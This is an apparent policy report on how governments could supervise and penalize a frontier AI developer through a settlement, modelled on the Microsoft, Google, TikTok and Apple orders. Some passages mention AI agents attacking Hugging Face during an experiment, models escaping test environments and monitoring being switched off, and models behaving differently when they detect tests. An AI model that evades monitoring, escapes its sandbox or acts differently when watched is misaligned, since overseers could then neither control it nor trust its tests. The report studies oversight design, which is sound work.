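The D.C. Circuit held in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it reversed an order to split the company in two. Microsoft then settled with the United States and nine states. It made no admissions but accepted duties for five years under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), and three engineers to help enforce them. The Google judgment later copied much of this design.

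| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three experts in software design and programming | Five experts in fields such as software, AI, economics and privacy |
| Who chooses them | The governments choose one, Microsoft one, and those two choose the third | The United States, a group of states and Google choose one each, and those three choose two more |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
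| What they may see | Source code, documents, computer systems and staff | The same, plus algorithms |
| To whom they report | The governments, every six months | The governments, every three months for three years, then every six |
| Can the governments use their reports in court? | No | Yes, to enforce the judgment |

Nine days after the judgment, the government proposed the first two members, Harry Saal and Franklin Fite. The third, Edward Stritter, followed in late January 2003, according to the documents in Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*. Anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve only if both sides agreed.

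Because the committee's findings could not be used in court, government lawyers had to gather their own evidence to prove any violation that Saal's team reported to them. They could do so because the judgment also let them inspect source code and interview employees. The ban on using the findings probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, since nothing they told the committee could appear in its testimony. But it also meant that the people who understood a violation best could not explain it to the judge.

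For several duties, the governments also had to give Microsoft a reasonable chance to fix a problem before going to court. Fixing the problem was no defense if the violation was knowing, willful or systematic.

### Years of work on documentation

Most of the committee's work concerned Microsoft's duty to make its communications protocols available on reasonable terms. A communications protocol is the set of rules that two computers follow when they exchange messages. Windows PCs used Microsoft's protocols to communicate with Microsoft's servers, the machines that store files and run programs for an office network. The judgment required Microsoft to make the protocols available so that a rival's server could work with Windows PCs as well as Microsoft's own servers did.

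Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who entered the judgment, thought this duty would keep its other terms relevant as software moved from PCs to networks. The clause is only one sentence long, but carrying it out required documents that an outside engineer could use. Much of the information they needed to contain existed only in Microsoft's source code and in what its engineers knew.

The committee had engineers test the documents by trying to use them. When a description was missing or wrong, they logged the problem and asked Microsoft to fix it. By 2006 so many problems were unresolved that Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation, and the parties extended the protocol duty by two years.

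Some of the states then asked the court to extend the other duties too. The United States objected, but in January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly granted an extension, partly because Microsoft was five years late in supplying satisfactory documents. She later extended the judgment again, to May 2011, so a five-year judgment lasted eight and a half years. The heading of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) lists the 2006 and 2009 changes.

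In later years hundreds of Microsoft employees and contractors worked on the documents, and in February 2008 the company announced that it would publish more than 30,000 pages of them. The number of open errors was a poor measure of progress, because a committee that hires more testers will find more errors even while the documents improve. William Page and Seldon Childers of the University of Florida, who studied the program, wrote a second article on measuring compliance. An order for an AI developer would raise the same problem. The parties could set a fixed task in advance, such as having an outside engineer build a working program from the documents alone, and judge compliance by whether the engineer succeeds.

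### Did Microsoft's committee work?

Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, conclude that the protocol duty failed. It was by far the hardest and most expensive part of the judgment to enforce. Few companies wanted the licenses, and the duty did not open the market for PC operating systems to more competition. Page and Childers also criticize how the governments enforced the duty, but they object more fundamentally to the duty itself, because the protocols had almost nothing to do with the case the government had proved and no court had found that Microsoft used them to exclude rivals.

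They think courts should punish illegal conduct, ban its repetition and otherwise leave markets alone, because judges have many other cases, can't watch an industry continuously and rule only after the facts are old. They quote Kollar-Kotelly's remark that designing a remedy for Microsoft was like "trying to shoe a galloping horse." Page notes in *Section 2 Symposium* that the Justice Department later cited the protocol duty as an example of a challenging and controversial remedy in a report on monopoly law.

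Andrew Gavil and Harry First are more sympathetic to the prosecution in their 2014 history, *The Microsoft Antitrust Cases*, but also stress how difficult it was to get effective remedies. In *Designing the Technical Committee*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge Microsoft's committee favorably and draw on it in a plan for Google's. Their contributors include people from DuckDuckGo, a search engine, and adMarketplace, an advertising company. Both companies compete with Google and would gain from a strong committee, so their praise deserves somewhat less weight.

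These verdicts can be reconciled, because a committee can do its job well even when the duty it helps enforce is a bad one. The engineers found errors that lawyers could not have found, and the documents did become usable. In December 2012 the makers of Samba, free software that lets other systems work with Windows networks, released a version that could replace an important Microsoft server product. They credited Microsoft's official documentation and its test labs, though a European order had helped them get the documents. But the release came ten years after the judgment, and by then many of the customers whom rivals might have won in 2002 were moving to phones and online services.

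The protocol duty also shows that a committee's success depends heavily on being given something it can test. Its engineers could check whether a document was accurate, but they couldn't make anyone buy a license or make a rival operating system succeed. An AI safety order that asked engineers to certify a developer's models as "safe" would give them a task much closer to securing those outcomes than to checking a document.

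### Europe's browser screen

When the European Commission accepted Microsoft's browser-screen commitment in 2009, it relied on periodic reports from the company rather than placing anyone inside it. The screen worked at first, and by November 2010 people had used it to download 84 million browsers.

Then the Windows 7 Service Pack 1 update left out the screen, and about 15 million people didn't see it for 14 months. In December 2011, when the screen had been missing for more than half a year, Microsoft told the Commission that it was complying. Microsoft later blamed a technical error and apologized. The breach led to the €561 million fine, and the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, conceded that the Commission may have been naive to let Microsoft check its own compliance.

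A Commission official could have caught this breach without access to source code by buying a new computer each month, turning it on and looking for the screen. An order should require someone to test on a schedule whatever can be checked from outside, so that the engineers inside the company can focus on what nobody else can see.

The Commission had tried a more intrusive approach in an earlier case, when it ordered Microsoft to pay for a monitoring trustee with powers to investigate the company. An EU court struck down that part of the decision in 2007 because the Commission had no authority to impose it. But Microsoft offered the browser screen as a commitment, so the Commission could have made a trustee part of the agreement.

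Europe still relies on self-reporting in places. From January 2027, search engines that license Google's data in the EU will have to pass external audits, but DuckDuckGo complains that nobody outside Google will check the figures Google reports about its own costs and how it filters the data (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

### Google's judgment and its reach into AI

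Google did not agree to its judgment. The United States and a group of states sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopolies in search and search advertising. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and chose rules about conduct instead (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025). He entered those rules in December in the *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which lasts six years from February 2026.

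Google has to share some search data with qualified rivals and supply them with search results and ads. Rivals may use the shared data to serve people through chatbots as well as search engines. Google also can't require a phone maker to distribute its AI chatbot, Gemini, as a condition of getting its app store, and contracts that pay for distributing Gemini can last no more than a year.

The trial was about search, but Mehta extended the judgment to generative AI so that Google could not use the same tactics in the next market. The judgment defines generative AI products as those whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, so a tool that only writes code would probably fall outside it. The data-sharing clause does not require Google to hand over ranking signals or finished language models. The committee can therefore check how Google distributes its AI products,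 but the judgment does not make it responsible for checking whether they are safe.

Rules about payment and the choice of members protect the committee's independence. Google pays the members and their staff, and failure to pay promptly is itself a violation. If Google thinks a bill is too high, it must put the disputed amount in escrow and prove to the judge that the bill is unreasonable. The committee normally recovers the cost of defending its bills even if it loses. Google can object to another side's choice of member only on grounds such as a conflict of interest.

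Unlike the Microsoft judgment, Google's lets the governments present the committee's reports as evidence, though committee members do not have to testify. Members must tell the governments at once if they suspect a breach or an attempt to get around the judgment. They may not discuss their work publicly, so outsiders will find that work as hard to judge as the FTC's assessments.

Google also needed government approval for its internal compliance officer, the employee who runs its compliance program. The governments interviewed its first candidate in early 2026 and turned that person down. They accepted the second, Terry Morrison-Wells, head of enterprise risk management at Google's parent company.

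### The committee's first year

The judgment gave the court 60 days to appoint the committee's five members. Mehta appointed the first three on January 21, 2026: Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). Abowd, an economist, had been chief scientist at the US Census Bureau, where he worked on protecting personal data in published statistics. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that the three later chose Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive.

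The three appointed members could not start work until they had contracts covering their services, confidentiality and protection from lawsuits. Negotiating these with Google and the governments took until March 30, 115 days after the judgment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) says that over the next five weeks the three created a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, bought a web domain and looked for the other two members.

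In early May they still had no agreement that would let them see Google's source code. Google had sent its first draft in mid-April. The governments had also asked Google on April 2 for an interview with an employee who knew about security standards, and a month later Google had not named one. This is the governments' account, and they had an interest in blaming Google for delays. But Mehta had expected slow progress, and the six-year term allows a year to set up the committee and its procedures.

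Google and the governments next disagreed over what Google could learn about the committee's sources. Companies that complain about Google, or want its data, have to give the committee confidential information. Google wanted its lawyers to have automatic access to everything the committee *considered* when making a recommendation. The governments wanted to limit this to material the committee had *relied on* for the important parts. Mehta largely sided with the governments in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), issued on May 29, because companies might tell the committee less if they expected Google to see it. Google can still ask for more material and take a refusal to the judge.

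An AI developer's employees and outside researchers would have the same worry, and probably more to lose. An order should specify in advance how much the developer can learn about a complaint and the person who made it. The Google judgment already lets the committee keep a complainant anonymous.

In June Mehta agreed that Google deserved more information about the committee itself but worried about a "battle royale" over it, according to May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026). In August the parties were still working out who would cover the committee staff's legal costs if someone sued them, but they had agreed on where staff could work after leaving, according to the U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026). The judgment bars members and staff from working for Google or a competitor for a year after they leave, unless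 the judge makes an exception. Because "competitor" covers makers of AI chatbots, the proposed list of forbidden employers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and the company formerly called xAI.

That list would make recruiting harder for a committee that inspects a frontier developer. The engineers most able to spot a weak test environment work at these companies or hope to, and a year away is a long time in their field. A ban on working for the inspected developer still seems justified. For jobs at its rivals, a narrower rule against working on the same kind of system might protect secrets without driving away most candidates. An order could also provide pay for departing staff during the waiting period.

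The governments expected rivals to start receiving data and search results no earlier than late fall 2026 or early winter 2027. In October, they and Google were still arguing about what the judgment required. Google said the governments wanted measures beyond anything the court had imagined, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

An appeal could still undo the whole arrangement. Google has appealed, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The governments have also appealed and want the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports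 that the two sides jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as soon as December 9.

A company that consents to a decree normally gives up its right to appeal, so a settlement avoids this uncertainty. It can also avoid most of the delay. Google and the governments had to negotiate the committee's contracts after the judgment, when Google had little reason to hurry. In a settlement with a frontier developer, the state could refuse to sign until the committee's members had been chosen and every confidentiality, indemnity and source code agreement was attached. The members could then start on the day the judge approved the deal.

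### TikTok's draft agreement

Governments don't always accept an offer of inspection. The US government feared that China could use TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. In August 2022, after long negotiations with a federal committee that reviews foreign investment, TikTok submitted a draft National Security Agreement of about 90 pages.

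TikTok's proposed agreement with the US government was more elaborate than either antitrust judgment. A separate American subsidiary, with directors approved by the government, would control US users' data. The software company Oracle would store the data, inspect TikTok's source code and build the app from the inspected code. The agreement would also provide for outside monitors and auditors, and let the government suspend TikTok in the United States after certain violations. TikTok says it spent more than $2 billion carrying out parts of the plan without a signed agreement.

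The government decided that it couldn't verify compliance. According to its lawyers, TikTok had about two billion lines of code, and Oracle estimated that reviewing them would take three years. TikTok's engineers would keep changing the code in the meantime. The government also didn't trust ByteDance to report its own violations and doubted that government staff had the resources to find them. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it.

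TikTok sued, arguing that the agreement would have protected national security with much less harm to free speech. It also complained that officials had stopped engaging seriously with its proposal. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 and deferred to the government's judgment that the agreement was inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it the next month. The Court held that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive way of protecting Americans' data.

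Both courts held that the government could reasonably refuse to rely on the monitoring, without deciding whether it would have worked. The case also concerned national security, where judges give officials unusual latitude. It therefore doesn't prove that engineers can't supervise a large software company. In January 2026 TikTok's US business moved to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept less than 20 percent, and Oracle still got a role in checking its security. The government evidently thought inspection was useful once it trusted the owners more.

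The case sets a sensible condition for any AI settlement. Inspection can catch mistakes and discourage cheating, but if the government thinks a developer will deliberately deceive its inspectors, it should seek a remedy that works even if the deception goes undetected.

### What engineers could check at a frontier developer

Before the Hugging Face attack, engineers placed inside OpenAI could have spent an afternoon trying to reach the internet from the test environment and finding out who could switch off the monitoring. Repeating a developer's own safety test would probably take them days or weeks. For that work, the order should require the developer to provide the exact version of the model and enough computing power to run it.

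Reading all of a developer's code would be slow, as TikTok's case suggests, and would not answer the most important question, which is how the model behaves. That behavior comes mainly from the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as an engineer reads a program. Researchers can interpret parts of a model, but inspectors mostly have to run it and watch what it does. Even a long run of clean tests would not be conclusive, because a model that can detect tests may behave differently in ordinary use.

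Inspectors can keep up better if they review changes instead of starting from scratch each time. The Google judgment offers a model, since it will require Google to send the committee periodic reports on changes to its advertising auction that meet certain criteria, and to say whether it has publicly disclosed each one. Google doesn't have to report its auction experiments, only the lasting changes that result from them. That exemption makes sense for advertising, but it would be dangerous in an order for a frontier developer, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an experiment.

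The committees' biggest weakness is that they are slow. Between August and December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Google's committee took almost that long after the judgment to start real work, and Microsoft's committee spent years on documents for software that customers were already replacing. Even a report every three months would often come too late. A committee for a frontier developer would need members on site, access that does not require a new request for each model, and notice before a dangerous test begins.

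Even then, neither of the existing committees could have stopped an attack. Google's committee can investigate, make recommendations and alert the governments. The governments can then ask the judge for an order, but only after Google has had a chance to object. That process could take longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in five days.

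## Making a breach cost more than it gains

Inspectors can tell a government that a developer has broken its agreement, but the developer has little reason to care unless the breach costs it more than it gained. The economist Gary Becker made the basic calculation famous in 1968. Let *d* be the chance that the government detects a breach, *e* the chance that it then wins a penalty, *P* the size of the penalty, *t* the number of years before the company pays, and *r* the yearly return the company can earn on the money in the meantime. Then

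expected cost = *d* × *e* × *P* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

A company that thinks only about money will keep its agreement when this cost exceeds the gain from breaking it.

Suppose a decree requires an outside review before each release, and a developer skips the review to release a model two weeks early. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. If the new model raises revenue by 10 percent, two extra weeks of sales are worth about $50 million. Suppose also that the government has a 30 percent chance of detecting the breach and then a 50 percent chance of winning. If the company pays the penalty three years later and can earn 10 percent a year on the money until then, a $50 million penalty has an expected cost of $5.6 million. To make the breach unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed $444 million, almost nine times the gain.

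These probabilities are invented, but the formula shows that better enforcement could do a lot to deter breaches without larger penalties. A penalty of $76 million would be enough if frequent inspections raised the chance of detection to 90 percent, clearer duties raised the chance of winning to 80 percent, and the company had to pay within a year. The formula leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which makes a breach less attractive, and the value of beating a rival to market, which makes it more attractive.

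### What the statutes allow

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of one of its orders, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). If a company continuously fails to obey an order, each day counts as a separate violation. Federal agencies have kept their 2025 maximums because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

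California has a special penalty for disobeying an injunction against unfair competition. Under Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a company owes up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, and each day of continuing conduct counts separately. The intent requirement could be a serious obstacle in AI cases. By definition, a developer does not intend a loss-of-control incident, so the penalty might apply only to the choices behind it, such as starting a test without the required review.

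The total penalty depends mostly on how a judge counts violations. According to Tushnet (2017), in *People ex rel. Flippo v. Silva, 2017 WL 5712601, No. H041209*, a judge applying California's Unfair Competition Law decides case by case what one violation is and can count either victims or acts. The table applies the maximum penalties to 80 incidents, about the number OpenAI reported to California, as if each had broken an order. The count by day assumes every incident lasted five days, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The count by person assumes each incident affected 1,000 people.

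| What counts as one violation | Violations | FTC maximum | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | California maximum | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each incident | 80 | $4.2 million | 0.03% | $480,000 | 0.004% |
| Each day | 400 | $21.2 million | 0.16% | $2.4 million | 0.02% |
| Each affected person | 80,000 | $4.2 billion | 33% | $480 million | 3.7% |

OpenAI took in $4.2 million about every three hours in 2025. Only counting violations by person produces a total large enough to worry the company, and that method fails when agents damage computer systems without harming many identifiable people. California's AI safety statute, SB 53, would allow $80 million if each incident also broke the company's published framework. These penalties are all maximums. A judge can order much less after considering the harm, the company's net worth and any steps it took to correct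 the problem. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5*, the parallel statute on false advertising, lists these among the factors.

Penalties for violating FTC orders have varied widely as a share of revenue. Google's $22.5 million penalty was 0.06 percent of its 2011 revenue, or about five hours' worth. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, but its violations went on for years, and the penalty was only about 3 percent of its revenue from 2013 through 2018.

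Spreading payments over time also lowers the real cost of a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle a child-safety suit by 29 state attorneys general. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger than the second* (Hong, 2026) puts the full sum at 1.17 percent of the company's market value. If Meta paid it in ten equal yearly installments and could earn 10 percent on its money, the present value would be about $10.5 billion.

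A penalty can also rise with the company's gain. A California banking statute caps most penalties at $1 million, or $5 million for continuing violations, but makes another exception when the violator profits (Public.Law's *Financial Code section 5310*). A federal bank fraud law with the same structure lets the penalty rise to the amount of the gain or the victims' loss. Even a penalty equal to the gain would be too small to deter a company that expected to escape detection most of the time. A settlement with a developer could use a multiple of the gain, although the parties would argue about how much releasing a model early had been worth.

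### Contempt

A judge can also enforce a consent decree through contempt. *Civil* contempt is meant to make a party obey or to compensate the other side for its losses. For example, a judge could fine a developer $1 million a day until it turned its monitoring back on. The developer could end the fine by complying, so it would have no right to a jury. In federal court, whoever alleges the violation must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. *Criminal* contempt punishes past disobedience. It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, for serious punishments, a jury.

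This distinction is awkward for AI safety because most incidents will be over before a judge hears about them. Announcing the fines in advance does not solve the problem. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had warned a striking union that it would pay $100,000 for each violent breach of an injunction and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. The union kept breaching the injunction, and the fines reached $64 million. The US Supreme Court held that the $52 million owed to the state and two counties was criminal punishment, so the union should have had a jury trial.

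The "fair ground of doubt" rule further limits civil contempt. It comes from the case of Bradley Taggart, whose former business partners sought legal fees from him after a bankruptcy court had released him from his old debts. The lower courts disagreed about whether a sincere belief that they were acting lawfully was enough to protect the partners. The Supreme Court said it was not, but also rejected a standard that would punish them regardless of what they believed. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) explains that a judge can find contempt only if there was "no objectively reasonable basis" for thinking the conduct lawful.

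State courts may have even less power. A California statute caps the fine at $1,000 for each act of contempt, though a judge can jail someone until they do what an order requires. If California settled its suit against OpenAI, the state would be unwise to rely on contempt fines.

### How a judge enforced an order against Apple

The 2025 contempt ruling against Apple shows that a company may still keep much of what it gained from a breach even when a judge acts forcefully. The injunction Apple violated came from a trial, not a settlement. Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, had sued over Apple's App Store rules. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to allow buttons, links and other messages that direct customers to buy digital goods outside the store. The injunction took effect in January 2024, after appeals. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*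 (2026) reproduces the main rulings that followed.

Apple allowed links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases customers made within a week of following one. It normally took 30 percent of in-app purchases, so a link saved developers only three percentage points, less than it cost them to process a payment themselves. Apple also limited links to five templates. It put a full-page warning in front of the outside website, and its employees had discussed how to make the warning "scarier."

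Apple told Judge Gonzalez Rogers that a consultants' report supported the commission. After the first hearings in May 2024, she doubted this account and ordered the company to produce its internal documents. They showed that Apple had chosen the rate in July 2023, about six months before the date on the report. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt and banned all commissions on purchases outside apps, effective immediately. She also found that Alex Roman, Apple's vice president of finance, had "outright lied under oath," and referred him and the company to federal prosecutors for investigation.

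Apple did not have to pay a contempt fine, partly because Epic had not asked for one. It had to pay only for the review of documents it had wrongly tried to withhold and for Epic's legal fees on that issue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers left it to prosecutors to decide whether Apple should lose what it had gained from the violation. Apple had disobeyed the order for 15 months to protect revenue the judge said was worth billions, and the ruling did not make it give any of that revenue back.

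In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but reversed the permanent ban on commissions. The ban resembled a criminal punishment because Apple could do nothing to end it. The appeals court suggested banning commissions only until the judge approved a reasonable one. Under such an order, Apple would lose commissions for as long as it delayed. Swift and May (2026) report in *Apple loses bid to stay app commission process pending US high court* that Apple asked to pause the process of setting the commission during its next appeal, and Gonzalez Rogers refused, complaining of "delay, delay, delay."

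The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't address what the company did. It will hear arguments on January 11, 2027, according to the Court's docket in *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). Apple points out that the injunction never mentioned commissions and argues that companies deserve explicit notice of what a court forbids. The Ninth Circuit answered that a commission can be high enough to prohibit links in practice. Epic says Apple's test would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*), because a company could invent a new evasion each time a judge banned the last one.

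The federal government took neither side but agreed with Apple that violating an injunction's spirit is not the right standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026). Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia backed Epic (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

A government that settles should spell out in the order what the developer may not do, in case Apple wins its argument against Epic Games that a company is in contempt only if it breaks an order's express terms. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Armour* in 1971 that judges must find the scope of a consent decree within its "four corners," because each side gave something up to get that wording. An order that requires outside testers, for example, should also forbid the developer to charge them, delay their access or limit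 what they can publish, since those are the obvious ways to allow testing in name only.

### Penalties agreed in advance

The parties can avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on how much the company will pay for each kind of breach. Federal environmental decrees often do this, with daily amounts that rise the longer a violation lasts. The government still has to prove the breach, but the parties don't have to argue about what counts as one violation or whether the company intended it. The company's consent also distinguishes these payments from the fines in *Bagwell*. California courts can refuse to enforce a contractual payment that bears no reasonable relation to the harm the parties expected, so the state should record how it chose the amounts, especially in a memorandum of understanding.

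A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would keep up with a fast-growing company better than a fixed sum. The European Commission can charge a company that is breaking its antitrust commitments up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue for each day until it complies. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum would have been about $1.8 million a day.

Large penalties also give a company more reason to hide its accidents. In the first example above, the company expects a $444 million penalty to cost it only $50 million, because it will probably escape detection or win in court. If the penalty after promptly reporting an accident is $60 million, the company does better by keeping quiet. The reduced penalty for a prompt report must therefore be below $50 million. The reduction should apply only to accidents, because otherwise a company could skip a review on purpose, gain $50 million, report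 itself and keep the difference.

### Holding executives liable

Shareholders bear most of a company's penalty, while the executive who ordered the breach may already have collected a bonus for launching on time. A much smaller penalty can deter that executive if they are personally liable for it. Federal injunctions normally bind a company's officers as well as the company, and an officer who knowingly disobeys one can be held in contempt. A settlement can also require executives to sign personal certifications, as Mark Zuckerberg has to at Facebook.

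The FTC has also written orders that still apply to an executive who moves to another company. In 2023 it finalized a settlement with Drizly, an alcohol delivery company whose security failures had exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The order requires Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security program at any future company he runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people.

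The conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, shows that prosecutors will pursue an executive who deceives a regulator. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and concealed the theft from the FTC. A jury convicted him in 2022. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation and questioned why prosecutors had not also charged Uber's former chief executive. A badly designed AI settlement could similarly put the risk on a safety officer who signs reports but has no power to stop a launch, so settlements should require whoever can approve a dangerous test to sign for it.

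### When a penalty comes too late

Some AI accidents could cause more harm than any developer can pay for. Suppose a shortcut creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that eliminated the danger, even though the precaution would prevent ten times that much expected harm. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Raising the penalty cannot solve it, because the developer would already be bankrupt. Money also cannot retrieve a model that thieves have copied or bring back people who have died.

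One answer is to punish failures that come before a disaster. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have been far worse. A judge would have to estimate the risk of something that did not happen. A settlement can avoid this by listing early failures that trigger a penalty, such as a missing log, a failed connection check or an escape that harmed nobody. Inspectors can look for these every week, so they are more likely to detect a breach, and the developer can afford the penalty. The listed failures have to be good signs of danger, though, or the company will spend its time avoiding paperwork violations.

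A stop order goes further by making the developer halt an activity until it has fixed a problem. It can prevent harm as well as punish, and its cost grows with the value of the work it delays. If a developer gained two weeks by skipping a review, a two-week stop would cancel the gain without arguing about revenue. If the chance of detection were only 30 percent, the stop would have to last almost seven weeks to deter the shortcut. In federal court, an order that ends when the company meets a stated condition also fits civil contempt better than a fixed punishment does. A mistaken stop would be costly, however, so the order should cover only the activity that went wrong.

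The government can also ask for money before any breach occurs. Under a 1977 federal law, coal companies must post a bond before they start surface mining, and they get it back after they restore the land. A bond from an AI developer would make collection faster and more certain. If a neutral expert could release the money to the state within weeks, and this raised the chance of a penalty after detection to 90 percent, the amount needed to deter the two-week shortcut would fall from $444 million to about $185 million, even if the chance of detection stayed at 30 percent.

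The state should not let a developer guarantee its own bond. Regulators let some large coal companies back their cleanup obligations with only a promise to pay, and by 2016 three of them were in bankruptcy with more than $2 billion in such promises outstanding. A developer's promise could become worthless in the same way after a serious accident, so the state should require cash or a guarantee from a bank that has not lent heavily to the AI industry.

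## Revising terms as AI changes, and keeping them in force

The Covered Test clause applies only when a developer has told a model to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. If later models start doing this during ordinary work, the clause won't cover it, and the parties should be able to amend the clause within weeks. But it should be much harder to drop the clause because a new president dislikes it or a new owner finds it expensive. An AI settlement needs to be easy to update as the technology changes and to stay in force when governments or owners change, and the default rules of American law don't serve either need very well.

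### How the terms of an order change

Federal judges modify consent decrees under a test the US Supreme Court set in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with a separate cell for each inmate. Before they finished it, the number of inmates outgrew the plans, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells. The trial judge refused because older case law required a "grievous wrong" caused by unforeseen conditions.

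The Supreme Court relaxed the standard for revising a decree. The party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the revision is suitably tailored to the new circumstances. New facts can justify a revision if they make compliance much more onerous, make the decree unworkable, or make enforcing it harmful to the public.

Under this test, a party ordinarily cannot rely on events it actually anticipated when it signed. Everyone who signs an AI settlement today expects models to improve, so a developer could argue that a more capable model is no reason to reopen the terms. California, where Bonta sued OpenAI, has a looser standard. A judge there can modify an injunction if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if doing so would serve "the ends of justice." Even so, a state would be safer writing a revision procedure into the order.

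The FTC can reopen its own administrative orders without going to a judge. By statute, it can change an order when it believes that new facts or law require a change, or "if the public interest shall so require." It first sends the company the proposed changes and its reasons. The company has 30 days to answer, and the commissioners then decide, sometimes after a hearing. The company can challenge the result in a federal appeals court.

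Every order also needs an end date. FTC orders usually last 20 years, and the term restarts if the government sues over a breach. The Justice Department often left expiry dates out of its antitrust decrees until 1979, and in 2018 it counted nearly 1,300 old judgments still in force. The right length for an AI order is hard to choose. OpenAI released a new model about every two months in late 2025. At that pace, a six-year order like Google's would have to cover about 36 models.

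### The attempt to tighten Meta's order

In May 2023, three years after Facebook's privacy order took effect, the FTC tried to tighten it (FTC, 2023). The changes would have barred the company, by then called Meta, from making money from data it collected from people under 18, even after they became adults. Meta also would have had to wait to launch any new or modified product until its assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. The order would also have covered any company Meta bought.

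Besides the assessor's findings about the privacy program, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken two promises. Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that a person had not used for 90 days, but some kept getting data until mid-2020. Messenger Kids was supposed to let children talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but it had let others into group chats and video calls.

Some of this evidence was already old, because the assessment covered a period that ended in April 2021, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). The law firm Kelley Drye called the proposal "extraordinary" in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. Even Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who voted to start the process, questioned whether the limits on minors' data had enough to do with Meta's earlier violations.

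Meta went to court instead of answering the FTC's proposal within 30 days. It asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, to stop the FTC. Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction. Two days later Meta filed a second suit, arguing that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional. Another judge declined to halt the proceeding, and the second suit has been on hold since June 2025, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). Meta answered the proposal in April 2024, after several extensions. In January 2025 the commissioners decided that they had the power to modify consent orders, but they put off deciding on the proposed changes.

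Meta then won an appeal. The 2020 settlement consisted of a five-page court order and a long attachment listing Facebook's duties, which the FTC also issued as its own order. Kelly had treated only the five pages as the court's order. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that the attachment was part of the court's order too, mainly because Kelly's own 2020 opinion had described it that way. The D.C. Circuit relied on *Kokkonen*, the case about when a judge can enforce a settlement. A judge's continuing jurisdiction usually helps the government, but here it gave Meta an argument for keeping the FTC out.

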